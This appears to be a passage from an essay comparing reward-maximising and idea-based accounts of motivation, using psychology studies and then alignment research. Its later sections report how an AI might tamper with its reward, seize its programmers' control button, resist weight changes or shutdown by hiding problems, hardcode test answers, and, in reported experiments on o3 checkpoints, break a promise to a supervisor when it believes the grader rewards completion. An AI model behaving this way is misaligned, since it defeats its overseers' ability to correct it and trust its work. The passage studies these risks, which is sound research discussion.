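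Researchers could test the two explanations by drawing attention to the win of 140 before participants begin to plan. If people stop searching because they reach the loss first, they should now choose the route more often, even though they already knew about the win. Researchers could also check whether losses of 20 stop the search more often than gains of 20. Byrnes's account suggests that losses should stop it at least slightly more often, whereas in the model both are equally likely to stop it.

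### Learning where to look

People can also plan badly because they never look at the later rewards. In *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues hid rewards along branching three-step routes. Participants paid $1 to uncover each reward, so the researchers could see what each person considered before choosing. Rewards ranged from -4 to 4 on the first step and from -8 to 8 on the second, and were -48, -24, 24 or 48 on the third.

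The most efficient strategy is to start at the end. The first two steps can change the total by at most 12, so a route ending in a win of 48 earns at least 36, which is the most a route ending in a win of 24 can earn. Once a person finds a 48, another route can beat it only through better early steps, and it isn't worth paying to look further.

On the first trial, 38 per cent of untrained participants in Lieder and colleagues' control groups looked only at first-step rewards. Some took the first positive one they found. We would expect this of people who act on the first idea that seems good, but it is also a way to search for a high total that takes little effort. It needn't mean that they valued the later rewards less, since they hadn't seen them.

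The researchers then built a computer tutor. When participants chose a poor place to look, it made them wait and showed them a better one. In the first experiment, the share who looked only at immediate rewards fell from 45 per cent to zero, and the share who started from the end rose from zero to 51 per cent. Without the tutor, 26 per cent learned to start from the end. People trained by the tutor earned $36.20 per trial afterwards, while those who had practised without it earned $24.60.

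In another experiment, some people only read about the strategy, while others also practised it with the tutor. A day later, they all tried a harder problem with five steps. Those who had only read about the strategy earned $24.20 per trial, and those who had also practised earned $38.00. A video demonstration worked as well as practice. So a general principle may have little effect until people learn to apply it, even when they have good reason to use it.

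These results suggest that some apparent impatience comes from where people look, but they don't favour idea-based motivation over maximising. Lieder and colleagues derived the strategy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for thinking. It was to find one attractive destination, stop considering alternatives and go there. An efficient maximiser can therefore look very much like someone who acts on the first really good idea.

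### Goals as a source of value

The experimenters in Lieder and colleagues' task decided how much each destination was worth, but outside the laboratory people often decide for themselves what counts as success. In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield argue that animals and people keep track of their current state and the state they want to reach, and value whatever brings the two closer. The desired state may be a full stomach, but people can also aim for a finished novel or a faster time over ten kilometres.

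Suppose a woman is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If we measure her distance from her goal in a straight line, it is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A meal that removes her hunger reduces the distance from 5 to 4, so it is worth 1. If she first drinks enough to remove her thirst, the distance falls to 3, and the same meal then reduces it to 0 and is worth 3. The meal's reward therefore depends on what else she lacks.

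This account leaves open whether people maximise total reward. If each reward is a reduction in distance, the undiscounted rewards along any route add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so food and water in the example are together worth 5 in either order. A person could be maximising that total, or could be acting because finishing the novel seems like a good idea.

Distance alone can't explain which goals people adopt, because people, like Gershman's agent, could keep choosing easy ones. A maximiser could choose goals by expected surprise, as Gershman proposes. On the idea-based account, people adopt a goal because the thought of it appeals to them.

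Kinley describes evidence that the way people think of a goal affects how much it motivates them. In an experiment by Noelia Vasquez and Roger Buehler, imagining success at an academic task motivated students more when they thought of the work as being the best they could be than as trying hard. Kinley argues that an image can stand for something a person cannot directly picture. For example, a student who imagines her graduation cares little about the feel of the gown, but the scene reminds her that she wants to be an educated person. This changes the idea that motivates her without changing the effort or its results.

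### Good intentions and missing actions

People often judge a plan to be good, sincerely intend to carry it out, and then don't, which is a problem for the idea-based account. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75 per cent of untreated people on intention, but higher than only about 64 per cent on behaviour.

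Intentions therefore influence behaviour, but much less than we would expect if judging a plan good were enough to make people act on it. Part of the gap may come from measurement. A questionnaire can record a small change in how strongly someone intends to exercise, while illness or bad weather can stop them from exercising.

Byrnes replies, as he does about the gym, that the earlier judgement and the later decision are about different thoughts. In the evening, a man likes the idea of getting fit by running tomorrow, but at seven the next morning he is thinking of leaving a warm bed. Hyperbolic discounting offers another explanation, because the discomfort of getting up is now immediate while better health is still months away. He may also forget, in which case he never thinks of running.

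If-then plans can help. The man decides, "If I have finished my coffee, then I will put on my running shoes," instead of just resolving to run more. Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of such plans, also in 2006, and found that they improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. This is surprising if people maximise discounted reward, since the plan doesn't make running more pleasant or bring its benefits closer. But the plan could still help a maximiser by reminding him to run, or he could treat it as one of Ainslie's personal rules and expect to lose reward by breaking it.

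Gollwitzer and Sheeran think the plan links a situation to an action, so that people notice the situation more easily and start the action almost automatically. This fits the role Carruthers gives to existing goals better than it fits Byrnes's account. On Byrnes's account, finishing the coffee may remind the man to run, but he should drop the idea if the thought of running is unpleasant. Byrnes could answer that the man now thinks of putting on his shoes, which is easier to accept than running five kilometres in the rain.

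### Testing the thought at the moment of action

Byrnes's reply would explain nothing if the only evidence for what the man thought at seven were that he stayed in bed. Researchers need to change the thought independently and see whether behaviour changes too.

Suppose volunteers have agreed to run at seven every morning. Each day, their phones show one of three messages, chosen at random: a reminder to run, a request to picture how they will feel afterwards, or a request to picture the first cold minute outside. The volunteers then rate how appealing a run seems at that moment. They have all run often enough to know both the cold and the satisfaction, so they learn nothing new from the messages.

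The plain reminder shows how much of the problem is forgetting. If a fixed discount curve explains the rest, volunteers at seven should be less willing to run than they were the night before, but equally willing whichever message they get. On the idea-based account, picturing the satisfaction should make running more appealing and more frequent, and picturing the cold should do the opposite. If the messages strongly changed the ratings but not who ran, Byrnes's reply would be hard to defend.

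The ratings alone wouldn't settle the matter, because a man who has already decided to stay in bed may say that running seems unappealing. Choosing the messages at random avoids this problem, since his decision can't affect which one he receives. Volunteers might still treat a cheerful message as encouragement from the researchers, so they would need to know it was chosen at random. A defender of maximising could also say that the messages changed people's forecasts of how good the run would be, which the researchers could check by asking for those forecasts. If volunteers made the same forecasts after every message but ran more often after picturing the satisfaction, a change in expected reward would not explain the difference.

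## What the difference implies for AI systems

Alignment researchers study how to build AI systems with the goals their designers intended. In many of their arguments, they assume that an AI trained by reinforcement learning will do whatever brings it the most future reward. If so, an AI able to reach the computer memory that records its reward might set the reward as high as possible and then stop anyone from changing it back. Researchers call this tampering wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever for hours to send current into their own brains.

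People matter to this argument because, as Byrnes writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, human brains are the only known example of general intelligence, and reward shapes what they learn. Yet people often turn down reward they know they could have. For example, Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is sure it would give him intense feelings, but the thought of taking it doesn't appeal to him, because his valence predictor learns from feelings he has had and hardly at all from reading about other people's. Someone maximising expected reward would be tempted as soon as he believed the reports.

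### An AI built like a brain

Byrnes's conclusions apply to a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, one that learns and decides the way he thinks the brain does. Programmers would write its reward function, which would serve the same purpose as a person's innate circuits. The AI would learn its own concepts, and experience would attach valence to them. It would want the things that its positive concepts stand for, and it couldn't want anything it had no concept of. Similarly, a person can't long to meet a kind of cat they have never heard of, even if they would love it on sight.

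Suppose an AI gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. Byrnes expects it to want the button pressed, and to seize the button if it can. But it may not want to break open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it understands the wiring, because that would destroy the thing it cares about. If it ever did short the wire, the reward would train its predictor and it would want to do it again, much as people become addicted to a drug after trying it.

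One reader found this too delicate to rely on, because a stupid AI might be satisfied with videos of the button, and one slightly cleverer than its designers planned for might start to care about the wire. The reader thinks evolution, not learning within a lifetime, gave people their attachment to real things. Byrnes replies that videos would soon lose their appeal because no reward would follow them, and that understanding how a drug works doesn't make anyone an addict. He doesn't claim to know a reward function that would make such an AI safe.

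Byrnes used to argue that such an AI would also blur the line between means and ends, because the brain does the same calculation whether a thought is appealing in itself or as a step towards something else. In January 2026 he deleted that passage, saying that everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant. The reward function itself can blur the line. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. A robot rewarded for vacuuming, because vacuuming usually leaves the floor clean, may learn to vacuum a floor that is already spotless.

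He still expects circular preferences in people and machines. In his example, a prize winner can choose five lovely plates (A), the same five plus ten ugly ones (B), or five ordinary plates (C). No one has run this experiment, but giving each lovely, ugly and ordinary plate an illustrative value of 10, 1 and 6 respectively shows how circular preferences could arise.

| Prize | Total value | Average value |
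|---|---|---|
| A: five lovely plates | 50 | 10 |
| B: five lovely, ten ugly | 60 | 4 |
| C: five ordinary plates | 30 | 6 |

B seems better than A because the extra plates come to mind, C seems better than B because the ugliness of the set comes to mind, and A is clearly better than C. These preferences form a circle only because each comparison draws attention to something different. Someone who always used the total, or always the average, would have no circle. No reward function can represent such preferences, since the reward hypothesis requires that preferences not run in circles. Byrnes thinks that intelligent agents tend to remove the circles they notice, because they can then satisfy more of their other preferences at once.

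Such an AI could also have preferences about its own preferences, because it can think about them. Byrnes would have some motive to avoid nihilist philosophy if he suspected that reading it would make him stop caring about his children. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that an AI that wanted to like or dislike something would find a way to do so.

### Whether it would resist being changed

Innate circuits can change what a person wants within moments, as when nausea makes even the idea of cake unpleasant. Byrnes saw this as a possible safety feature for AI. If programmers gave an AI several drives and combined them as a weighted average, they could change its long-term plans immediately by altering the weights.

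A reader asked whether the AI would let its programmers change its weights. If it doesn't calculate future reward, it might know that the change was coming without being moved to prevent it, as Byrnes knows about cocaine without wanting any. But the reader pointed out that an AI that wants to win a video game will dodge an enemy it has never met, because it can see that the enemy would stop it from winning. It could see just as easily that new weights would stop it from getting what it wants now. Byrnes agreed that, other things being equal, an AI with preferences about the future state of the world would "definitely want to grab control" of the programmers' button.

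On the idea-based account, an AI might not care about its stream of reward, but it would still have a reason to resist being switched off, because it would protect whatever it did care about. An AI that plans well will prepare for the possibility that its programmers will switch it off, perhaps by hiding from them that anything is wrong. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes compares this to packing a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed.

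This reasoning depends on the AI having preferences about the future, particularly the distant future, because control gained now may take time to become useful. Byrnes doesn't think a powerful AI must have only preferences of this kind. People also care about things like keeping a promise, and human societies have still built science and a global economy. But he doubts that programmers could avoid the problem by leaving out preferences about the future, because an AI without them would achieve little and a less careful company would build one that had them.

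### Reward that shapes an agent without becoming its aim

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a related argument in 2022 about existing artificial neural networks. He discussed policy-gradient methods, in which the agent acts and receives a reward, and the training program then adjusts the network so that rewarded actions become more likely in similar situations. Reward therefore changes the agent, but the agent may or may not come to want it.

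Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner expects training to strengthen whatever in the network produced the action, such as a tendency to pick up things that look like rubbish. If the robot has never acted in order to get a reward, training can't have strengthened that motive. The robot may later discover that a person rewards it by pressing a button. But if the robot pressed the button, that would train it to care about buttons instead of rubbish, so a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason not to press it.

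Two common arguments support the opposite view. The first relies on proofs that certain learning methods eventually find the behaviour that maximises reward. Turner replies that these proofs require the agent to explore far more than it could in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most of what people want is something else.

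Some critics think Turner chose too narrow a class of methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program pursues reward by design if it uses a model of the world to find the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward. Turner accepts this for some idealised agents. Byrnes thinks that whether a planning agent pursues reward depends on how it scores its plans. An agent that scores them with learned valence may reject a plan that it correctly predicts would bring more reward.

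Turner had assumed that an agent early in training would know nothing about reward, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. He later acknowledged that language models are a problem for this assumption, because they first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it about AI and reward. A language model can therefore produce the thought "the grader will like this" from the start, and if a high score follows, training can strengthen that thought. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that mainly pursues the reward signal for its own sake.

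He also warns against treating every kind of cheating as evidence for it. A model that copies the expected answers into its program to pass the tests has found an unintended way to score well, but it may not be aiming for the score itself. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, models that had a chance to rewrite their own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to testing for motive by changing what a model believed about its grader, the program that scores its answers. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders want honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished at all costs. They then gave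 both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of OpenAI's o3 training run | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as reinforcement learning continued. These figures come from intermediate versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't describe the model that the public used. They also don't refute Turner, whose claim concerns a system that would choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. The results do show that a model can learn to act on a belief about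 what earns reward, which the robot in Turner's example never did.

### One score at the end

Papers on training language models still use the formula for discounted return, but usually without the discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. In many of them, the model writes its whole answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gets a single score at the end. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026), for instance, gives a reward of 1 on the last token if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Longer tasks can work the same way. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a model issues commands over many turns, and tests at the end determine whether it has passed.

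According to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), the usual reason for setting γ to 1 is to avoid penalising long answers. With γ = 0.99 per token, a correct answer of 100 tokens would be worth 0.37 at the first token, but one of 1,000 tokens only 0.00004. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that discounting would shrink the training signal, since the reward comes only at the end.

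Many of these methods have a second setting, λ, which affects how the training program divides credit among tokens. *TPPO* (2026) explains that lowering λ gives more weight to nearby changes in the estimated value of the answer so far, and less to the distant final score. This resembles discounting, but if the value estimates are accurate, λ doesn't change which answers the training favours on average.

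When there is one final score and no discount, as in Go, the summation and switch rules agree, so the dispute over whether people add up successive rewards doesn't matter. It could matter when rewards come along the way. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward for each turn and makes the discounted sum the objective. Companies may train their own models differently from these published methods.

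### The training discount and the horizon of a goal

When γ is 1, every reward counts fully until the answer or task ends, and later rewards don't count at all. A γ of 1 therefore doesn't mean that a trained model cares equally about all future time. We also can't infer from this cutoff how far ahead the model's own goals reach. Training can favour a model whose goal is for its program to pass today's tests, and equally one whose goal is for the company using the program to prosper in five years, because both would write working code. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a shorter horizon, in which an AI might pursue reinforcement of each individual action instead of a high reward for the whole task. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that models with different motivations can behave almost identically in training but lead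 to radically different outcomes once people put them to use.

The discount affects what a model learns to do. *GEM* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small language model had to guess a number between 1 and 50, and was told after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. With γ = 0.9 per turn, success on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 and success on the twelfth only 0.31. Models trained with lower discount factors took fewer turns, approaching the efficient strategy of halving the remaining range each time. But a model that uses this strategy may have learned only how to play the game well, without coming to prefer earlier rewards.

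Brains may show the same separation. If human dopamine neurons discount as steeply as those of mice, then people learn partly from steeply discounted rewards and still save for retirement. That would be a reason not to infer a system's goals from its training discount, but we still wouldn't know what goals a language model has. Byrnes says we can't extrapolate between language models and brain-like AI, because language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. A reader of his proposal for a field of reward design sees more in common, because reinforcement learning then selects among the behaviours that a model could imitate. But a language model has no hunger, no innate circuits that correct its guesses, and no lifetime of small rewards, so evidence that rats count later food pellets, or that people neglect how long a pain lasts, doesn't settle how a language model pursues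 its goals.

Researchers could directly study how far ahead a model's goals extend by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. They could teach one copy of a model that its grader scores the work as soon as it is finished, and another copy that the grader waits a month to see whether the work still holds up. If the second copy put more effort into lasting quality than the first, the model's apparent concern for the future would depend on when it expected the score.
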